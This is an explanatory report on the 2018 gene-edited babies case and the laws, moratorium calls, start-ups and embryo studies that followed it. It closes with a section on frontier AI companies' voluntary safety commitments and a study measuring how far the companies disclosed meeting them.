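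Other scientists say they objected. Rudolf Jaenisch, the MIT biologist who had argued against human cloning in 2001, heard about the plan before any pregnancy and told He Jiankui it was nuts. Porteus, who had helped write the 2017 report, spent most of an hour in early 2018 telling him to stop. Two unnamed sources told Cohen that Pei Duanqing, a Chinese stem cell scientist who had also helped write the report, strongly criticized him a few months before the births became public.

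Mello's objection is the best documented because it survives in an email from the time. Most of the other accounts come from interviews after the scandal, when having objected helped a scientist's reputation.

If these accounts are accurate, the main effect of private disapproval was that the critics stopped hearing about the project. Jaenisch and Porteus heard nothing more, and Porteus assumed he had won the argument. Quake, who stayed friendly, continued to receive updates.

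### Why nobody raised the alarm

Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, summarizes the reasons that the scientists who knew have given for keeping quiet. Some were unsure what He Jiankui intended, some thought they had dissuaded him, and others felt bound by confidentiality. The most common explanation was that there was no global body to report to. Quake told The New York Times that a gene-editing expert he consulted had seemed unsurprised by the pregnancy and had not urged him to notify "the mythical science police".

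Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, agree that it was unclear whom these people should have approached. An American scientist might not know which Chinese office was responsible or whether it would welcome a report. Kofler replies that anyone worried enough could still have written a blog post, or told a dean, the NIH or a scientific society.

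Each person left the problem to someone else. Quake relied on the hospital's committee, and Porteus told He Jiankui to consult senior colleagues in China. Pei was one of those colleagues, but if the unnamed sources are right, he also kept the matter private.

Chen and colleagues base the duty to report on professional codes, which require scientists to report suspected misconduct even when doing so hurts them. They do not think this was a case of easy rescue, where anyone who can prevent serious harm with little sacrifice must do so, because a scientist who spoke up might have lost collaborators and gained a reputation as a troublemaker. But Alta Charo, the bioethicist who co-chaired the 2017 committee, thinks scientists were not necessarily complicit if they advised a colleague to follow the rules in the hope that an institution would step in.

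Chen and colleagues argue that the silence made a difference, because the experiment ended within days of becoming public. The first news story appeared on November 25, 2018, and the Chinese government ordered the team to stop work on November 29. If Porteus had gone public after his argument with He Jiankui in early 2018, the news would have come out weeks before the transfer that led to the twins. Porteus has said that he regrets not speaking out.

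An earlier warning might have had less effect than the news of two births. The *People's Daily* website at first celebrated the babies as a historic breakthrough and deleted the article only after the international outcry. A private letter to a Shenzhen official might therefore have achieved little. But a public report would probably have forced the university and the hospital to say whether they had approved the trial, and both later denied approving it.

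Hurlbut told The Stanford Daily that he didn't think anyone could have changed He Jiankui's mind (*Stanford professor denies involvement in assisting postdoc in gene-editing babies*, 2019). That may be true, but it does not excuse the silence, because the authorities could have stopped him without changing his mind.

### The registry entry and the journals

The trial became public because He Jiankui wanted to publish it in *Nature*. The journal required authors to register any clinical trial before submitting a paper, so he registered the trial in China on November 8, 2018, about a month after the twins' birth. A reporter at MIT Technology Review found the entry and broke the story on November 25. He Jiankui then released videos about the twins, and the Associated Press published a report it had been preparing with his cooperation.

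If He Jiankui had registered the trial before enrolling the first couple, as leading medical journals had required since 2005, the public would have had more than a year's warning. About 60 people knew about the experiment or suspected it, but none of them exposed it. The late registry entry did, and a scientist had made that entry to follow a journal's rule. He's publicist had planned to announce the births alongside a published paper a month or two after the Hong Kong summit.

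MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) traces what happened to the manuscript:

- *Nature* received it by about November 19 and at first thought it worth sending to reviewers. It canceled the review on November 26, after the university said it had known nothing about the work.
- bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before review, warned that it might reject anything illegal or unethical and asked for 48 hours to decide. The team did not follow up.
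- The *Journal of the American Medical Association* had it under review by December 3, using 11 experts, about three times the usual number. One of them, the Harvard geneticist George Church, says that the journal rejected it in January 2019.

The journals denied He Jiankui the recognition he wanted, but *Nature* was willing to consider his paper until the scandal broke. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* later reviewed it, even though the journal had helped introduce the registration rule. Applied strictly, that rule would have excluded the paper without any ethical debate.

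### Chinese rules and the criminal case

China had prohibited what He Jiankui did but had attached no real penalty. In 2003, two ministries issued guiding principles on embryonic stem cell research that ruled out placing a genetically modified embryo in a womb. Rules for fertility clinics from the same year, which Huang's team had worked under, banned altering the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction.

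*Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* lists two more sets of rules that he broke, from 2016 and 2017, on ethical review and biotechnology safety. All four were departmental rules or guidance without effective punishments, so officials could hardly have held him to account under them. Townsend (2020), in *Human genome editing: how to prevent rogue actors*, finds that the experiment broke administrative regulations and ethical norms but was not illegal under Chinese civil or criminal law at the time. Some news coverage, including Scientific American's, is therefore only loosely correct in saying that China had laws against gene-edited babies.

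Prosecutors therefore had to find another offense. On December 30, 2019, a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two embryologists, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, of practicing medicine illegally, because none of them had a doctor's license. All three pleaded guilty. Liu (2020), in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, gives the sentences:

| Defendant | Prison term | Fine |
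|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui | 3 years | 3 million yuan (about $430,000) |
| Zhang Renli | 2 years | 1 million yuan |
| Qin Jinzhou | 18 months, suspended for 2 years | 500,000 yuan |

The court did mention soft law, finding that the three had deliberately violated state regulations on research and medicine and crossed the limits of medical ethics. But the conviction depended on their lack of medical licenses, and Townsend suggests that three licensed doctors might have done the same thing legally. According to Liu, similar conduct would have carried a maximum sentence of 10 years in Britain and 20 in France.

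### Whether the academies' criteria gave him cover

He Jiankui used the American academies' work to support his case. MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* reports that his hospital application stated that the academies had approved embryo editing for serious disease "for the first time". The application did not reflect the conclusion in the academies' report that heritable editing was not ready to try in people. In November 2018, over dinner with the organizers of the Hong Kong summit, Charo asked him whether he understood the report's principles. He replied, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria."

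The record does not support him:

| What the 2017 report asked for | What He Jiankui did |
|---|---|
| No reasonable alternative | Washed the sperm, which already protected the child from the father's virus |
| Prevention of a serious disease | Edited embryos that had no disease, against a possible future infection |
| A gene version common in healthy people | Produced new changes in CCR5 instead of the natural protective one |
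| Credible safety data | Had published little of his animal work |
| Strict oversight | Relied on an approval that investigators called a forgery |
| Long-term follow-up of the children | Planned to monitor the twins for 18 years |

He could plausibly claim to have met only one of these, the follow-up plan, and his arrest made it unlikely that he would carry it out. Richard Hynes, who co-chaired the committee with Charo, says in Scientific American's *Scientists Call for Do-Over for Rules on Creating “CRISPR Babies”* that "he broke all the rules". The same article reports that some committee members had already seen a need for more detailed guidelines, and that phrases such as "reasonable alternatives" gave a rogue scientist an excuse.

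He Jiankui's team also published its own nonbinding ethical principles for gene editing in *The CRISPR Journal* at about the time the births became public. The twins had already been born, which makes the principles look like a justification after the fact, and he had not followed some of them himself, as *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* notes. The journal later retracted his team's paper, which had declared no competing financial interests although he held shares in genetic testing companies.

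The academies' report may have made the experiment more likely. Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?*, argue that what leading American and British scientists said and did may have led He Jiankui to expect a welcome. His application is good evidence that he saw the report as useful, because he wrote the application at the time and not in his own defense afterward.

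But the report cannot have given him the idea, because Quake had heard about the plan six months before the report came out. At that time, the most prominent text was still the 2015 summit statement, which demanded broad societal consensus. Charo doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him, and her view is supported by the fact that he ignored a plain ban in the rules of his own country, China.

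He Jiankui also seems to have discounted the threat of disgrace. One of his advisers, Bill Efcavitch, warned him about the risk to his career but did not dissuade him. Charo got the impression that He's hero was Robert Edwards, the IVF pioneer whom critics denounced in 1978 and who later won a Nobel Prize. A scientist who expects similar vindication may take condemnation as a sign that he is ahead of his time.

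Citing the American academies in his application may not have helped He Jiankui get the hospital's approval. If the committee members' signatures were forged, no committee read the application.

The report may still have made other people less alarmed. Quake told The New York Times that many people would have called the project legitimate research, and that he saw no scientific consensus against editing CCR5. If every major academy had said that nobody should do this under any circumstances, a hospital's approval letter might have worried him instead of reassuring him. There is no direct evidence that the report had this effect, and it also helped at least one critic. Porteus, who had helped write the report, applied much the same test when he told He Jiankui that the project did not address an unmet medical need.

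He Jiankui would probably have gone ahead whatever the academies had written in 2017. Their wording gave him a better argument and may have made it easier for others not to intervene.

### The response in Hong Kong

The Hong Kong summit opened on November 27, 2018, two days after the experiment became public. Its organizers had invited He Jiankui to speak about his earlier research. They still let him speak, but in a separate session, where he described the experiment, revealed the second pregnancy and took questions for 40 minutes. Other scientists examined his slides and concluded that both twins might still have a working copy of CCR5, in which case neither would be protected from HIV.

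The organizers' closing statement, which appears in the National Academies' *Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2019), called the procedure irresponsible and contrary to international norms. It criticized the medical reason for the edit, the study's design, the protection of participants and the secrecy. The organizers asked for an independent assessment of the claims, an international registry of experiments and a permanent forum for discussion. By August 2019, when Cohen's account appeared, no independent investigation had taken place.

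The official record of the summit also states that the organizing committee had not known about the attempt to start a pregnancy. Porteus and Pei were both on that committee. Porteus knew of the plan but thought he had talked He Jiankui out of it, and Cohen's two sources say Pei knew about the implanted embryos.

The presidents of the two American academies responded that it would be irresponsible not to follow the criteria in the 2017 report. Critics were unimpressed, since He Jiankui had cited the same report in support of his experiment. The presidents also conceded that scientists needed more specific standards.

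### Rogue scientist or failed system

David Baltimore, who chaired the summit, told the audience after the talk that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". In Cohen's *After last week’s shock, scientists scramble to prevent more gene-edited babies*, he adds that "we had no authority to stop him". Baltimore contrasts this with recombinant DNA, where scientists reached international agreement without any international authority and, as far as he knows, everybody kept to it. (Cline's gene therapy experiments in 1980 are an awkward exception.)

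Others blamed one man. The Guangdong investigators said that he evaded supervision in pursuit of fame and profit. Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing expert at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Medical Xpress that the team "went rogue". Braun and Meacham (2019) report in *The trust game* that 122 scientists in China signed a statement calling the affair unfair to their many honest colleagues.

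Church, who was not among the 60 and defends parts of the experiment, replies that He Jiankui "had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'". Church also believes that the Chinese government must have known, mainly because it watches its citizens so closely, but that is weak evidence about a particular laboratory. William Hurlbut complains that people who had supported He Jiankui abandoned him, and thinks everyone should admit what they knew.

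His son Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, goes further. He thinks the story of one rogue among responsible scientists suits the field's leaders because it hides their own failure to draw a clear line. Hynes answers that the 2017 committee had asked for government regulation as well as self-regulation, and that one failure does not make self-regulation useless.

Both accounts are partly right. He Jiankui appears to have deceived the institutions that could have stopped him, which is what people usually mean by a rogue. But he was open with many scientists who had no formal power over him, and they could have told those institutions. Musunuru later broadened his explanation in The Economist's *The affair of the gene-edited babies rumbles on*, where he blames a scientific culture, in China and elsewhere, that rewards sensational work and being first.

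The legal scholar Hank Greely told the Associated Press that scientists can shun a rule-breaker, journals can refuse his papers, and employers and funders can turn him away. Much of this happened to He Jiankui, who lost his university post and the leadership of his company. In *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, Greely (2019) asks the leaders of science to deter such experiments and to create ways of disclosing them. Disclosure addresses the more obvious gap, because nobody can use these penalties to stop an experiment they have not heard about.

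### One breach among many laboratories

A single breach like this one is weak evidence that the norm had no effect. No other group that had edited human embryos by late 2018 is known to have started a pregnancy. CRISPR is cheap, and He Jiankui was not a leading figure in embryo editing, so probably many more teams could have tried than were publishing on the subject.

Suppose there were 100 such teams. We should expect about one breach if the norm cut each team's chance of going ahead from 5% to 1%, preventing about four other attempts, but also if the chance was already 1% and the norm did nothing. Which explanation is right depends on how many other teams were tempted to go ahead.

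A little evidence suggests that others were tempted. Steve Lombardi, a business consultant, says half a dozen investment groups were interested in hearing He Jiankui's ideas for a gene-editing company. He Jiankui also discussed opening a clinic with John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, though Zhang says he considered CRISPR too unreliable to use on babies. This interest suggests that someone else might eventually have tried, but it is not evidence that a second team was ready in 2018 and held back because of a declaration.

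This may also not have been the only breach. When Quake forwarded news of the pregnancy in April 2018, the expert who received it replied that he had assumed someone had already done it. No earlier case has come to light, but this one became public because He Jiankui wanted a paper in *Nature*. A clinic that wanted only paying customers would have had no reason to register its trial.

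## Germline editing since 2018: criminal law, moratorium calls and start-ups

No gene-edited baby is known to have been born since the three children from He Jiankui's experiment, though a clinic could have produced one secretly. Scientists have kept issuing statements against heritable editing, but over the same eight years governments passed stricter laws and researchers discovered dangers that few people knew about in 2018. Any of these might explain the apparent restraint.

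### New laws and an old budget clause

Prosecutors could charge He Jiankui only with practicing medicine without a license. China closed that gap in March 2021, when it became a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) write in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that the affair sped up Chinese lawmaking on research ethics. China's main public funder of basic science refuses to pay for heritable editing, and in July 2024 the science ministry issued guidelines that rule out clinical research on it.

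These laws followed a scandal rather than a declaration. A Chinese guideline had ruled out such pregnancies since 2003, but the government added a specific prison term only after He Jiankui had ignored it. The academies' statements may have helped to make his experiment a scandal. David Baltimore and the British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, who both helped organize the gene-editing summits, describe the 2015 statement as a guidepost when the news broke in Hong Kong. It gave the organizers a list of conditions that the experiment had plainly not met.

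The American restriction is older. In December 2015 Congress added a clause to the FDA's budget, and it has renewed the clause every year since. Anyone who wants to test a new biological product on people must first apply to the FDA, whoever is paying, and can normally start 30 days after the agency receives the application. The clause forbids the FDA to acknowledge an application involving an embryo with a heritable genetic change and treats the application as never received, so the 30-day period doesn't begin and the trial cannot lawfully start.

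A House committee had put the clause in a draft bill by June 2015, half a year before the first summit, so the summit's statement can't have inspired it. The appeals in *Nature* and *Science* that March and the news about Huang's embryos in April could have inspired it. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it. In May 2019, six months after the news from Shenzhen, a House subcommittee left it out, and the full committee put it back the next month. Benjamin Hurlbut, the historian who faulted the field's leaders over the 2018 case, says in Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* that the clause has "held a line" while people debate whether the ban should be permanent.

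In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues published a survey of policies in 96 countries. Seventy countries prohibited heritable editing, five more prohibited it with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. Eleven allowed scientists to edit embryos for research. They counted guidelines as well as statutes, and they listed the United States as prohibiting heritable editing even though its ban has to be renewed every year. A doctor would therefore risk prison in fewer than 70 countries.

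### Denis Rebrikov's plan

In June 2019 a second scientist announced that he wanted to make gene-edited babies. Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist, ran the gene-editing laboratory at a large state fertility center in Moscow. He told *Nature* that he was considering disabling CCR5, the gene He Jiankui had targeted, in embryos from women with HIV. He soon switched to a gene that causes deafness and began talking to couples in which both partners were deaf because of it.

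Rebrikov had a stronger medical argument than He Jiankui, because these couples could not find an unaffected embryo by testing. Rebrikov also described his plan before acting on it, so others had time to object. In July the WHO's director-general asked regulators in every country not to allow such work until they had properly considered its implications. In October the Russian health ministry called it premature and endorsed the WHO's position.

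Rebrikov had said he would not go ahead without official approval. As of 2025, according to Zou and colleagues, he had not received it and had not attempted a pregnancy.

Rebrikov's case comes closer than any other since 2018 to showing that a nonbinding statement stopped someone. He wanted to do the experiment and had already edited embryos in the laboratory, and Russian law on embryos was unclear. But he was waiting for permission from the government, which ran the clinic where he worked, and a state employee can ignore the WHO much more easily than his own ministry. The WHO's statement probably mattered because it gave the ministry a respectable reason to refuse. Russian officials might have refused anyway, since the scandal in China was less than a year old and approving the plan would have brought them similar trouble.

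Denis Rebrikov's case also suggests that publicity matters more than a declaration's wording. He Jiankui and Rebrikov both knew that most of their colleagues were opposed. Rebrikov told reporters what he wanted to do, so the officials who could stop him found out in time.

### Proposals for a pause, a registry and a pathway

Three months before Rebrikov's announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They included Eric Lander, who led the Broad Institute, and Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who both helped develop CRISPR editing. They wanted each government to promise, without a treaty, to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, and decided that the use was medically justified and had broad support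 in its own society.

The director of the National Institutes of Health supported the call. Jennifer Doudna and David Baltimore did not, although both opposed any immediate use. Doudna thought the call mostly repeated what scientists had said for years. Later in 2019, she wrote that moratoria were no longer strong enough and that governments needed to regulate. Baltimore disliked the word "moratorium" because it suggested rigid rules that would be hard to change as the science advanced.

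Doudna's objection has held up better than Baltimore's. Governments never set up the system that Lander's group proposed, so the call for a moratorium added little to existing laws. Baltimore's worry about rigidity applies less to a proposal with a five-year limit, which would have expired by 2024.

Meanwhile, several bodies were working out how heritable editing might someday proceed:

- The WHO opened a registry of human gene-editing trials in 2019. In 2021 it published a framework for governing the technology and recommended a way for people to report unethical or illegal experiments.
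- An international commission, which the American academies and Britain's Royal Society had convened, published 11 recommendations in 2020. It would limit the first uses to serious single-gene diseases in couples with little or no chance of an unaffected child by other means.
- The International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing in 2021 from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". Critics thought this prepared the way for it.
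- The organizers of the third summit, in London in 2023, wrote that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" and that neither the safety standards nor the systems of governance were in place.

Stephen Quake and others said in 2018 that they had not known whom to tell, a problem the WHO's reporting proposal addressed. The registry depends on researchers to enter their own trials, and those who expect a prison sentence have little reason to do so. In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge concede that scientists still cannot monitor such work globally.

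South Africa briefly moved the other way in May 2024, when its health department issued research ethics guidelines with a section on heritable editing that Zou and colleagues found more encouraging than other countries' rules. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), the national ethics council withdrew that section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. The council began a wider consultation in October 2026. One participant, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar, argued that the constitution protects parents' reproductive choices and that the state would have to justify any restriction.

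No one is known to have attempted an edited pregnancy in South Africa while the section was in force. If a prohibitive text were all that held scientists back, a more permissive one should have attracted somebody. This is a weak test, though, because the section lasted only about a year and the ethics council says that it never authorized heritable editing as a treatment.

Baltimore and Lovell-Badge know of no attempt after He Jiankui's, but are "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint". They claim only that the statements guide scientists and give them a shared point of reference. Their judgment deserves some weight because they chaired the second and third summits and had reason to claim more.

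### A ten-year moratorium and the first companies

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing, together with the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade group. They argued that nobody had shown the technique to be safe, that few families needed it, and that there was no global agreement on its ethics.

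Their members mostly develop treatments that edit the cells of existing patients, so they gave up nothing by asking. They also had a commercial reason to fear a scandal. Edward Lanphier made much the same argument as lead author of the 2015 appeal in *Nature*, when he chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine.

The call did not stop entrepreneurs from starting companies, and at least one company was already at work. Bootstrap Bio, in California, was about 18 months old when Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported in June that it was raising money. The company asks on its website why only smart people should have access to "smart genes". One of its founders, Chase Denecke, suggested on a podcast that it might test gene editing on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical trials.

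In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called the Manhattan Project, soon renamed Manhattan Genomics. NPR (2025) described it as the first company to say publicly that it planned to make gene-edited babies. Tie had earlier announced a marriage to He Jiankui and then a separation. She promised to work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company closed in March 2026, and Tie blamed a conflict between the founders rather than the law or the societies' appeal.

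Tie started another company the same month, Origin Genomics, which aims to correct genes that cause severe inherited diseases. In its launch statement, the company said it would work only in the United States and that an independent ethics committee would oversee its research. Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that by September the company was testing its method on cells in New York.

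Preventive has the most money of the four. Fortune (2025) reports that it has raised $30 million and that its investors include Brian Armstrong, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A reporter told KQED, a California broadcaster, that Preventive's executives had said privately that they had found an interested couple with a genetic disease. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, called that inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until enough laboratory and animal research had shown that the technique was safe.

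Harrington's promise depends on who decides what is safe, and for now the company decides. The three societies want safety data from several generations of monkeys first, and estimate that the research would take much more than a decade. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a founder of another biotech company, said that with good funding someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. A company could honestly believe it had met Harrington's condition many years before the societies would agree.

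By November 2025 the societies were no longer appealing only to scientists. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* asked regulators, funders and journal editors to deny recognition to anyone who pursued heritable editing outside established ethical and legal frameworks. Even so, the Hastings Center, a leading bioethics institute, invited Tie to debate the Harvard bioethicist Glenn Cohen in April 2026, and *Trends in Genetics* published an opinion piece by her in September. Her hosts could reply that she has promised to obey the law and that inviting someone to debate is not an endorsement.

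### The Columbia embryos

The companies' prospects depend heavily on whether anyone can edit an embryo without damaging it. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and early embryos repair such cuts poorly. Several studies published after 2018 found that the cuts can leave up to half of an embryo's cells with missing or extra pieces of chromosomes. These findings made He Jiankui's method look considerably worse than it had when he used it.

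Base editing avoids cutting both strands of DNA by nicking one strand and chemically converting a single letter into another. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University posted results from human embryos in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers changed one gene that affects cholesterol and a pair of genes for the fetal form of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. They chose these genes because they had already been well studied in other cells, not because they thought anyone should edit them in a baby.

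The results were much better than with ordinary CRISPR, though not good enough for a pregnancy:

| Question | Result with base editing |
|---|---|
| Did the edit work? | In 77 cells from 13 embryos, 61% had the cholesterol edit in both copies of the gene, 23% in one and 16% in neither |
| Did the chromosomes survive? | The two targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells examined |
| Did the embryos develop? | About a third did when the team injected the editor as a protein, and none when it injected RNA instructions for making the editor |
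| Were all the cells in an embryo the same? | Seven of nine embryos were mosaics |
| Did it change other genes? | The hemoglobin edit also hit 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites, while the cholesterol edit hit almost none |

Mosaics remain the hardest problem, because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells to test. If a fifth of an embryo's cells lacked the edit and were scattered at random, a test of five cells would miss all of them about a third of the time. The cells clinics remove also come from the part that becomes the placenta, not the fetus. Jerabek and colleagues think editing within about 5 to 12 hours of fertilization might prevent mosaics, but they did not have enough data to tell. They call clinical use premature.

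They also note that neither edit would qualify for use in a baby under the academies' latest criteria, which allow only gene versions that are already common in people. This is a small sign that the researchers knew of the 2020 report, although they still did the experiment, which the report allowed.

In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, says that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities and that Egli's team may have broken it. She fears the work will lead to enhancement. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin, questions its medical purpose because the embryos carried no disease mutation to fix. Egli replies that the first goal was knowledge, and that the toxicity his team found is a reason not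 to edit embryos without a medical need.

The academies' statements supported laboratory research on embryos and contained no such agreement. If one existed, Mitalipov's team in Oregon had already broken it in 2017. Newcastle University (2026) announced another base-editing study in June, which used the technique to learn how cells in early embryos take on different roles. The stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler (2026) keeps to the older distinction in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, where he supports a temporary moratorium on edited babies but no ban on research like Egli's.

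The funding of the Columbia study shows how little the American government controls such work. Federal money can't pay for it, so the team relied on a Czech research institute, a Korean fund, the New York Stem Cell Foundation and Genomic Prediction, a company that sells genetic tests for IVF embryos. Because the study had no federal funding, no law required an ethics committee to review it. Egli says two committees reviewed it anyway, a practice universities adopted partly from the National Academies' 2005 guidelines.

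### What could stop a private company

A declaration alone does little to restrain a company with private money. Bootstrap Bio kept seeking investors after the societies' appeal, and Tie and Harrington announced their companies within six months of it. The declarations may still influence what the companies promise, since Preventive and Origin Genomics both talk about severe disease, safety and oversight. The companies also need to hire scientists, who care about their reputations. A reporter for the health news site STAT, in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, writes that some researchers privately favor embryo editing but are too timid to say so, and are no doubt mindful of what happened to He Jiankui. He lost his reputation and also went to prison, so it is hard to tell whether these researchers fear disgrace or prosecution.

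The American budget clause is a much firmer obstacle, because it applies regardless of who funds the work. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to change it, which suggests that the company could not simply ignore it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has also suggested relying on state "Right to Try" laws, which help patients get unapproved treatments. That seems unlikely to work, since federal law normally overrides state law.

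Going abroad is a more serious way around it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive was considering work in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries where Baylis and colleagues found a ban with exceptions. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor who later discussed a clinic with He Jiankui, has already done something similar. In 2015 he combined the nucleus of one woman's egg with the rest of another's to avoid an inherited disease. He had the embryo transferred in Mexico, outside the FDA's jurisdiction, and a boy was born in 2016. In 2017, more than a year after the birth, the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique.

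Patents may also restrain companies. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related method called prime editing, told Undark that its written licenses prohibit using them to modify the human germline. A company that broke this condition could lose its license or face a lawsuit, so a norm that began in nonbinding statements is now an enforceable contract term. The term would be less useful in a country where the institute holds no patent.

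Investors might refuse to pay for an experiment that could injure a child and end in court, but so far they have given Preventive $30 million. They will also want customers, and very few couples need editing to have a healthy child related to both of them. According to a 2019 estimate covering 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, such couples have fewer than a dozen babies a year in the United States. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start with these couples and later include those who produce only a few healthy embryos. Berry told the Berkeley conference that the technique is really only useful for enhancement. A company that needs a large market will be tempted to offer it for that purpose.

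The unsolved problem of mosaics is probably the tightest limit on a careful company today, since it would stop the work even in a country with no law against it. A reckless company could ignore the problem, as He Jiankui did, but in the United States it would still face the budget clause. If laboratories learn to edit every cell reliably, careful companies will be limited only by the law, in countries that have one. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson asked for enforceable international rules before that happens.

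## What frontier AI companies promised and how much they kept

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose models. Like the gene-editing start-ups, they rely mostly on private money and can work without grants or journals. Since 2023 they have promised to test their models, protect them from theft and, in the worst case, not build them. Most of these promises were not legally enforceable when the companies made them, but some were specific enough for outsiders to check.

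### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities, using both staff and outsiders (a practice called red-teaming)
- share information about risks with governments and one another
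- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- help people recognize AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly what their models can do, where they fall short and how safe they are
- do research on risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about it

The first version of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A company whose models trailed the leaders' would therefore have committed to little. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

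Sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included the leading American companies, Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France and two companies from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, which met in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to state the point at which a risk would become intolerable and what the company would do if the risk reached it. If safeguards could not keep the risk below that point, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

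Some companies already had such policies, called frontier safety policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. A typical policy lists dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add when a model acquires one of these abilities. The company sets the thresholds for these abilities, does most of the testing and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

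| Promise | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Safety policy by February 2025 | Nobody outside the company, unless it invites them |
| Companies' own safety policies | Set by each company | Mainly the company |

### What sixteen companies disclosed

The most thorough measurement covers the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insiders who might steal its model. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each question they could answer yes from those documents.

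The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%.

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right. There were three questions and no company got all of them, so with 11 zeros the average could not exceed 21%.)

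Scores on individual questions varied much more than the overall averages suggest:

| What the company had to show | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports on what its models can do | 16 |
| Reports on inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares nonpublic information with the government | 2 |
| Red-teams for every risk the commitments name | 2 |
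| Has a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

These scores measure disclosure, which can differ from conduct in either direction, as it did in transplant papers and trial registries. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights well without disclosing how. Secrecy about security can be sensible, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points.

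The scoring was also generous in places. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The average score for labeling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that don't generate audio or images passed automatically. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 76% of the answers. They settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors, and blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

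The scores can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported what their models can do, but a company that sells a model has to describe it anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that, within six months of making a promise, companies report what they did to keep it, partly so that outsiders can tell whether anything changed.

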